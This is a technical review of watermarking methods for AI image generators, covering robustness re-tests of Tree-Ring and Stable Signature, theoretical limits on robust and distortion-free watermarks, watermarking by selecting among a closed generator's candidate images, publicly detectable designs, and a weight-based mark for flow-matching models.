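The re-tests disagree on JPEG compression. Yeh and colleagues detected 99.7% of marked pictures at quality 20 and 93.6% at quality 10, where the damage is obvious. This agrees with the original AUC of 0.999. Lee and Cho detected only 55%, 47% and 43% with three different collections of prompts. Their version of Tree-Ring also missed 4% to 6% of unedited pictures, although it used a larger ring pattern, which should have made it more robust. Their low figures deserve some caution because they were comparing Tree-Ring with their own method. The figures may still be right, but they conflict with the original test and the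 StirMark test.

### Why the recovered noise is fragile

Yeh and colleagues argue that such weaknesses are built into any method that has to recover the noise. Inversion starts from a picture, where a small edit makes a small difference, and ends in an array of noise, where the difference may be much larger. They derive a limit on how much each step can magnify it. When the limits for all the steps are multiplied together, most terms cancel and leave

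$$L_{\text{inv}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_0}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_0$ belongs to the nearly clean picture and $\bar\alpha_T$ to the nearly pure noise. If $1-\bar\alpha_0$ is 0.0001 and $1-\bar\alpha_T$ is close to 1, inversion can magnify a difference up to 100 times.

The detector also has little room for error. Yeh and colleagues set Tree-Ring's threshold at a distance of 77.1 from the key, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Because inversion is never exact, unedited marked pictures already averaged 53.7, about 70% of the threshold. Using 90 inversion steps instead of 50 lowered that average only to 53.5. In a separate experiment, Ci and colleagues found that rotation raised the average distance from 51.5 to 78.9, while unmarked pictures averaged about 84. A typical rotated picture would therefore fall just outside the 77.1 threshold.

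The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yeh and colleagues draw. They prove that an edited picture can't lead back to exactly the same noise as the original. But a detector doesn't need the same noise, only noise that is close enough. For that looser requirement they guarantee detection if

$$L_{\mathcal T} \le \frac{R}{L_{F^{-1}}L_F\,r}-1.$$

Here $L_{\mathcal T}$ is the most an edit can magnify the difference between two pictures, and $L_F$ and $L_{F^{-1}}$ are the corresponding figures for generating a picture and for recovering the mark. $R$ is the detection threshold and $r$ is the error present without any edit. With $R = 77.1$ and $r = 60.5$, the largest error observed in unedited pictures, $R/r$ is about 1.3. If generation and recovery together can magnify differences by more than that, the right-hand side is negative and the formula can't guarantee that the mark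 survives any edit, even a slight blur. A mark can still survive without that guarantee, and Tree-Ring survives blur very well.

The proof also assumes that the distribution of noisy pictures is log-concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak, but real pictures tend to form many clusters. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the denoising network and about being able to invert the process may not hold in practice.

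The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its theorems. It also tested the natural remedy, a stronger pattern, which increased the distance between marked and unmarked pictures but ruined the images (for RingID, FID rose from 45 to 429). The paper recommends returning to marks that software adds to the finished picture. These marks avoid inversion, but anyone who runs the model can skip adding them.

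### Stable Signature after edits

Stable Signature's extractor reads the finished picture, so the argument about inversion doesn't apply to it. Fernandez and colleagues recovered between 88% and 99% of the message bits, depending on the edit. At 88%, a typical picture matches the owner's 48-bit message in about 42 places, just above the 41 needed for a false-positive rate below one in a million. If the errors were independent, about 79% of pictures would reach that threshold.

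Lee and Cho obtained a wider range of results. They report the share of bits read correctly for Stable Signature but the share of pictures detected for Tree-Ring. The binomial formula makes these measures roughly comparable. Requiring at least 33 of 48 bits to match keeps the false positive rate below 1%, and the last two columns below give the share of pictures that would reach 33 or 41 matches if bit errors were independent.

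| Edit (MS-COCO prompts) | Tree-Ring, caught at 1% | Stable Signature, bits read correctly | Stable Signature, caught at 1% (calculated) | Stable Signature, caught at one in a million (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Blur | 93.4% | 91.1% | over 99% | 94% |
| Central crop | 50.9% | 98.7% | over 99% | over 99% |
| JPEG compression | 54.8% | 80.6% | 98% | 26% |
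| Added noise | 41.2% | 72.1% | 76% | 2% |

At the same false-positive rate, Stable Signature does better than Tree-Ring on every edit in the table, most clearly on cropping. Its advantage on JPEG compression may be an artefact, because Tree-Ring did well in the StirMark test. At the strict threshold that Fernandez and colleagues use, Stable Signature would fail to detect the mark in about three quarters of the compressed pictures and nearly all the noisy ones.

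The calculated columns are rough estimates because the errors aren't independent. Some pictures keep the mark much better than others, which would raise the share detected where the average is below the threshold and lower it where the average is above. Rotation is the edit Tree-Ring survives least well, but Lee and Cho didn't include it in this comparison, so the results don't show whether Stable Signature would survive it better.

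## Which requirements conflict

Researchers have proved that some combinations of watermark requirements are impossible to meet under stated conditions. For other combinations, every method tested so far gives up some of one property to gain more of another, but no proof rules out a better method. A few combinations may be missing only because nobody has worked out how to achieve them.

| Properties in conflict | Status | Where the conflict applies |
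|---|---|---|
| Unchanged outputs and a detectable mark | Proved | Prompts with only one possible output |
| Marking a closed generator and judging single pictures | Proved | Methods that choose among finished, unmodified pictures |
| A lasting mark and an attacker free to rework the output | Proved | Attackers who can judge quality and make small random changes |
| Few false positives and heavy corruption | Proved | Marks stored as bits, once an attacker can randomise them all |
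| A strong signal and undamaged pictures | Seen in experiments | Ring patterns and decoder marks |
| Surviving edits and telling pictures apart | Seen in experiments | Marks tied to a picture's content |
| Detection by outsiders and protection from removal and forgery | Possible design gap | Detectors that reveal a secret to whoever runs them |

### Marks that need randomness

A distortion-free mark steers choices that the model would otherwise make at random, while leaving the distribution of a single output unchanged when averaged over the key. If a prompt has only one possible output, the marked model must return it too, so no detector can tell whether the company used a mark. Yossef and colleagues cite a more general result by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, who showed that the detection power of such a mark depends on how much randomness the model uses.

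The argument's only premise is that the watermark is distortion-free. Stable Signature is not, because its decoder changes the pixels, so it can mark a picture even when the prompt and starting noise fully determine the model's output.

A mark that must also survive edits needs more than random pixels. Suppose a model draws the same scene from slightly different angles each time. The pictures differ in almost every pixel, but a detector that ignores small changes of viewpoint would treat them all as one picture. Yossef and colleagues measure the useful variation with what they call semantic entropy. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and $d(X,X')$ is the distance between the lists for two pictures made independently from the same prompt:

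$$H = -\log \Pr\big[d(X,X')\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The entropy is high if an encoder rarely places two pictures from the same prompt closer than $\varepsilon$. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the entropy was 0.001 with the CLIP encoder, which placed 99.9% of pairs that close. Yossef and colleagues trained their own encoder to separate pictures from the same prompt while keeping each picture close to its edited versions. With that encoder the entropy was 1.345, and only about 26% of pairs were that close.

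### Choosing among finished pictures

A company that builds its product on somebody else's closed image generator can still generate several images and choose which one to give the customer. Yossef and colleagues use this choice to watermark the output.

The company requests $N$ candidate pictures for a prompt and runs each through the encoder. Random planes divide the space of encoder outputs into regions, each with a binary code, so similar pictures usually get the same code. A function $F$, which depends on the secret key, gives every code a score between 0 and 1. If all the candidates have different codes, the company returns the one whose code has the highest score. Averaged over all keys, each candidate is then equally likely to be returned, which makes the watermark distortion-free.

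The rule needs adjusting when candidates share a code. Suppose three of four candidates have code A and the fourth has code B. If the higher-scoring code always won, the company would return the fourth picture half the time instead of a quarter of the time. It therefore picks the code with the largest value of

$$\frac{\log F(c)}{n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of candidates with code $c$, and returns one of those candidates at random. If A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7, the values are −0.23 and −0.36, so A wins despite its lower score. Over all keys A wins three quarters of the time, which gives each of the four pictures an equal chance.

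To check a picture, the company computes its code and flags the picture if the code's score is high enough. This requires the encoder and the key but not the generator, so it is output-only detection. In the idealised scheme, an unmarked picture is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.99 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

However the company scores its candidates, it can return a picture that the detector flags only if the detector would flag at least one of the $N$ candidates. Each candidate is an ordinary picture, so the detector flags it with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. Adding up the $N$ probabilities gives

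$$\mathrm{TPR}\le N\times\mathrm{FPR}.$$

The limit holds for any encoder, as long as the generator produces the candidates independently and the company returns one of them unaltered.

| False-positive rate | Most the detector can catch with 32 candidates | Candidates needed before it could catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | at least 50 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | at least 500 |
| One in a million | 0.0032% | at least 500,000 |

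With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the detector must miss at least 96.8% of marked pictures. The real system missed more pictures than the limit requires, catching 13.5% of single pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tree-Ring caught all of them in the same test, because it changes the starting noise and the limit doesn't apply to it.

Detection improves quickly if the company can examine several pictures from one source, such as a social-media profile, and average their scores. Yossef and colleagues measured these detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% per batch:

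| Candidates per picture | One picture | Five pictures | Ten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 52.3% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 8.6% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| 32 | 13.5% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

This is consistent with the limit, because choosing each of five pictures from 32 candidates allows $32^5$, or about 33.5 million, possible batches. By the same argument, the limit is now 33.5 million times the false-positive rate instead of 32 times, which is too high to restrict the detector at any ordinary false-positive rate.

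Testing pictures in batches doesn't help a fact-checker who has only one picture, such as the one of Merz. It also works poorly unless most of the pictures in a batch carry the watermark. When only five of ten did, the detector identified 30.2% of batches. Cropping or shifting the pictures cut detection of ten-picture batches from 100% to 33.9%, while changes to colour, sharpness and compression cut it only to 93.3%.

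Yossef and colleagues also marked pictures from OpenAI's closed GPT Image service, requesting eight candidates for each of 300 prompts. Its pictures for a given prompt were more alike than Stable Diffusion's, and eight candidates had only 5.4 different codes on average. The detector identified 64.6% of single pictures and 98.0% of batches of five, but at a false-positive rate of 20%, which is far too high for a large platform. The company must also pay for every candidate it discards, which makes the method expensive.

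### An attacker who will accept any good output

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that an attacker can remove any watermark from a model's output without making the output worse, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The detector has a low false-positive rate. For any fixed output, only a small share of possible keys would cause it to flag that output.
2. The attacker can tell whether a changed output is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
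3. The attacker has a way to make random changes that preserves quality with some minimum probability.
4. A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good output to any other, and where it ends up doesn't depend on where it started.

An attacker makes a random change to the output, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is almost independent of the original output and therefore of the key, so the detector can do no better than it would on an unmarked output. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works, so a more secure key doesn't help.

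The attack succeeds with a probability of about

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{2},$$

or 45% if the false-positive rate is 10%. The factor of a half appears because Zhang and colleagues require the fourth condition only for outputs of at least median quality. Requiring it at lower quality levels too brings the success rate closer to $1-\mathrm{FPR}$. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, which revisits the theorem, (2025) states this more general version, with an adjustable percentile in place of the median.

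The second condition is plausible, since judging an output is usually no harder than producing it. An attacker can judge pictures with a network trained on people's preferences. The third condition is plausible too, because an attacker can repaint small patches of a picture with a freely available model. That condition fails for a prompt with only one good answer, but a distortion-free mark is also impossible for such a prompt.

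Zhang and colleagues use this connection in a thought experiment. Suppose a request has $N$ good answers, and the attacker adds the condition that a 256-bit hash of the answer, read as a number, must be below $2^{256}/N$. On average one answer qualifies, so a model that can satisfy the condition has no choice between answers left to carry a mark. Models in 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple hash functions, but the example suggests that a more capable model could make marks easier to avoid.

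The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Nobody can list all the good pictures for a prompt, and the number of steps needed to move freely among them could be enormous. The theorem relates the attacker's effort to that number but doesn't give its value.

The attack can still work without fully meeting this condition, because the attacker only has to push the detector's score below its threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Stable Signature by repeatedly masking a small random square and having Stable Diffusion 2 repaint it, until 100 changes had passed the quality check. The average p-value rose from 0.000006 to 0.059, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A provider that used Fernandez and colleagues' threshold of one in a million would have stopped detecting the watermark sooner.

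GPT-4's comparisons slightly favored the original pictures, with an average score of −0.088 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the one that made the pictures. An attacker with such a model could generate an unmarked picture instead.

Their test on text is more convincing in this respect. They removed three watermarks from text by Llama 2, using the much weaker T5 model to replace short passages. When T5 wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama version every time. The attack therefore produced text that T5 couldn't have written alone.

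The theorem allows the attacker to produce a different picture, as long as it answers the prompt equally well. An attacker who needs to keep one particular picture recognisable has less freedom. The theorem also doesn't rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes. Tests of cropping, blur and compression measure this weaker robustness. The theorem doesn't cover marks that the owner reads from a model's weights either, because the attack changes only the outputs, not the model.

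### When half the bits are wrong

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on judging quality. They treat a marked output as a string of fixed length, written in an alphabet of $q$ symbols, and let the attacker change each symbol independently. If the detector must also have a negligible false-positive rate on any fixed string, it can't withstand every attack that changes more than a share

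$$1-\frac1q$$

of the symbols. For bits, $q = 2$ and the limit is one half.

In the proof, an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. About $1/q$ of the symbols stay the same by chance, so the attacker changes about $1-1/q$ of them. The result is a random string that doesn't depend on the original. A robust detector would have to flag this string because it came from a marked output, but a detector with few false positives must rarely flag random strings. Even a detector that flags half of all random strings would miss about half of the strings this attacker produces.

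Francati and colleagues also show that a detector can get arbitrarily close to the limit. The owner uses a long random string as both the key and the mark, and accepts any string that differs from it in clearly fewer than half of its bits. An unrelated 16,384-bit string differs in 8,192 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 64. A detector that tolerates 45% errors would set its threshold almost 13 standard deviations below that average, so it would practically never flag an unrelated string.

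To see whether ordinary edits reach the limit, researchers tested the watermark by Gunn and colleagues, which sets the signs of 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. They edited marked pictures, estimated the starting noise by inversion and counted the signs that differed from those the watermark had set.

| Edit | Signs read wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | about 10% |
| Noise, blur and colour adjustments | up to 26% |
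| JPEG compression at quality 15 | 32% |
| Cropping, then padding with black | 16.7% |
| Cropping 15 pixels from each side, then enlarging | about 50% |

Francati and colleagues cropped and enlarged more than 1,000 pictures, and detection failed on every one, although the pictures looked almost unchanged. They point out that cropping doesn't corrupt each sign independently, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to this case.

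Padding keeps the remaining pixels at their original size, and the detector then misreads only about one sign in six, which suggests that much of the mark is still there. Enlarging the picture seems mainly to move the pattern away from where the detector checks for it. A detector that shrank the picture back and tried several positions might recover the mark. Each attempt would give an unmarked picture another chance to match, so the threshold would have to rise, as it does when a provider adds customers. Francati and colleagues didn't test such a detector, and the failure may be a weakness of the current one rather than a result of the mathematical limit.

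### Costs seen in experiments

Owners choose between picture quality and a stronger watermark when they set the weight of Stable Signature's perceptual loss or the strength of a ring pattern, but no theorem establishes how much quality they must give up.

Watermarks based on an image's content have a similar problem with the encoder. Yossef and colleagues compared an encoder that represents an image's style with one that represents its layout, and measured the share of initially detected watermarks that were still detected after editing.

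| Edit | Style encoder | Layout encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting as an oil painting, watercolour or pencil sketch | 25–37% | 86–94% |
| Shifting, cropping or mirroring | 56–90% | 24–26% |

An encoder that ignored both style and layout might withstand edits to either, but it would also distinguish less between the candidates, leaving less variation in which to embed the watermark.

Longer codes separate the candidates better but change more easily when someone edits the picture. With 32 candidates and 12-bit codes, the detector caught 88.8% of pictures before small AI edits, such as adding a cat in the background, and still caught 74.6% of those afterwards. With 16 candidates and 8-bit codes, it still caught 84.8% of the pictures it had caught before the edits, and it caught slightly more of the edited pictures overall (70.0% against 66.2%). These figures come from only 80 pictures and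 a false-positive rate of 20%, so the difference is uncertain.

Tying a mark to a picture's content makes the mark easier to lose when somebody changes that content. After an AI editor replaced the main subject, the detector with 12-bit codes flagged 23.3% of marked pictures and 16.7% of unmarked ones, so little of the signal remained. This helps against forgers who want to reuse a genuine mark on a different scene, but it also gives anyone willing to change the scene a way to remove the mark.

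### Letting outsiders check

If a company gives news outlets Stable Signature's extractor, they can also use it to erase and forge the company's marks. This conflict arises because the same secret is used to detect the mark and to protect it. Other designs might avoid the conflict.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a watermark can be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable if three components exist: a function that gives an image a short description that stays the same after permitted edits, a digital signature, and an ordinary watermark with room for both the description and the signature.

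The hard part is getting components that are good enough. The description must stay the same when someone crops the picture, but a forger must not be able to find a different picture with the same description. The mark must also carry far more than Stable Signature's 48 bits, because a standard Ed25519 signature alone takes 512 bits.

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) proposes detection keys that work only on certain kinds of output. A company might give a newspaper a key that detects marks only on pictures of people. Under the security definition, the key must not help its holder notice that other pictures are marked, or remove their marks by making small changes. The definition offers no such protection for pictures the key covers. It is compatible with the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues because it limits the attacker to small changes.

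### Wang's mark in a flow-matching model

Wang's own method is the one with a "yes" in every column of the comparison table. It marks a flow-matching model, which turns noise into a picture by following a velocity field. For any partly formed picture $x$ and time $t$, the network gives the direction and speed at which $x$ should change:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

During training, the developer mixes noise $x_0$ with a real picture $x_1$ as $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The network learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$ from the mixture $x_t$ and the time $t$. To make a new picture, the software starts from noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted velocities until $t=1$.

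Wang adds a small push to the velocities that the network learns:

$$s(x,t)=\sin(2\pi t)\,P c_m .$$

The vector $c_m$ represents message $m$ as one of 32 mutually perpendicular directions in a space of $k=32$ dimensions. The secret matrix $P$ maps it to a direction in the space of pictures, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The sine is positive in the first half of generation and negative in the second, so the model pushes the picture one way and then back. A second term in the training objective trains the network to produce this signal.

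To read the message, the owner sends $N$ random points and times to the velocity function and calculates

$$\hat s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sin(2\pi t_i)\,P^{\top}v(x_i,t_i).$$

Multiplying by $P^{\top}$ keeps only the part of each velocity that could contain the message. Multiplying by the sine again makes the early and late pushes add up instead of cancelling. If the push has strength $\epsilon$, its contribution averages $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}c_m$, because the average of $\sin^2$ is one half. The owner then picks the message whose direction best matches $\hat s$.

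Wang treats everything else in the velocities as Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ per query, and estimates the capacity as

$$C=\frac12\log_2\det\Big(I_k+\frac{N\epsilon^2}{4}\Sigma^{-1}\Big)\approx\frac{k}{2}\log_2 N+\text{constant}.$$

With 32 dimensions, doubling the number of queries should add 16 bits. The experiments don't test this, since they always use 4,096 queries and 5-bit messages. The messages are limited to 5 bits because 32 perpendicular directions can represent only 32 messages.

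The formula also assumes that the model's ordinary velocities average to zero when multiplied by the sine. But this multiplication contrasts the first half of generation with the second, so any systematic difference between early and late velocities would remain however many queries the owner makes. On models trained on MNIST, $\hat s$ had a length of 0.56 to 0.84 even without a mark. If part of this length doesn't shrink with more queries, the real capacity eventually stops growing.

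Within these limits, Wang recovered the right message in all 360 trials on 18 marked models. The marked models' FIDs were 0.95 to 1.10 times those of the unmarked models. With a wrong matrix, none of 50 attempts recovered the message, whereas guessing would have succeeded once or twice.

There is less evidence on false positives. The detector always picks one of the 32 messages, even for an unmarked model, so the owner must also check how strong the match is. Wang reports that the scores of marked and unmarked models were at least 8.4 standard deviations apart, but the tests included only six unmarked models. Repeating the queries on the same few models doesn't show how much scores vary among models trained by different people. When Chen and colleagues tried BlackMarks on a model of another design, it came within one bit of a false claim.

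### Testing the "yes" in every column

The watermark remains when the weights are copied, because it is in the network that produces the velocities. In the larger models, Wang adds the mark with a LoRA update and leaves the original weights unchanged. The owner would have to merge the update into the weights before releasing the model, or a user could leave the update out.

Its "yes" for black-box detection depends on access to the velocities. An ordinary image service doesn't give that access, so a thief who runs one blocks the check without doing anything special. Even if the thief did give access, the owner's queries might stand out, because they are random noise at every time $t$, whereas normal inputs look increasingly like pictures as $t$ approaches 1.

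The argument for quality has a gap too. Wang proves that the pushes add up to zero at a fixed point $x$, but the picture moves during generation. The early push takes it to a slightly different place, where the network may give a different velocity. A model with one number instead of a picture shows the effect. If its ordinary velocity is $v=x$ and the added push is $\epsilon\sin(2\pi t)$, the final value shifts by

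$$\epsilon\int_0^1 e^{\,1-t}\sin(2\pi t)\,dt\approx 0.27\,\epsilon .$$

The early push has more time to grow than the late push has to cancel it.

The effect is probably small for the tested models. The detection scores on CIFAR-10 imply a strength of about 1.25. If the network didn't react, this would move a picture by about 0.4 halfway through generation, compared with a length of about 55 for the starting noise. The small effect helps explain why FID barely changed, but it doesn't make the outputs statistically indistinguishable, which Wang's definition requires.

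If the pushes cancelled perfectly, the finished pictures would contain no evidence of the mark. Someone could then use the mark to prove who owns a model, but not to trace a picture.

The "yes" for keyed security applies only to reading the message, since the stronger signal on CIFAR-10 could reveal that a model is marked. The watermark may also be easy to remove. Wang accepts that an attacker can estimate the added push from queries alone, and a thief who runs the model could subtract that estimate from every velocity. This should hardly affect the pictures, because the pushes nearly cancel.

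Five bits can distinguish 32 customers. Wang tried to embed more bits on MNIST by using several sine frequencies at once or by dividing the generation time into segments.

| Design | Message length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sine wave | 5 bits | 100% |
| Two frequencies | 4 bits | 75% |
| Four frequencies | 12 bits | 75% |
| Two time segments | 4 bits | 75% |
| Four time segments | 12 bits | 58% |

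The parts share the strength of the original push, so each is harder to read. How bad the result is depends on what the accuracy measures. If it is the share of bits read correctly, 12 bits at 75% can carry only about 2.3 bits of information, less than the original design. If it is the share of complete messages read correctly, getting all 12 bits right 75% of the time might be more useful than getting 5 bits right every time.

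Using more perpendicular directions would allow more messages, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 such directions, which limits messages to 11 whole bits. Longer messages would need directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and Wang leaves that to future work.

The closest Wang comes to testing fine-tuning is training the MNIST models for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. The models kept their watermarks, but the training objective rewarded the watermark signal throughout. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen copy would leave out that reward and train towards velocities without the watermark's push.
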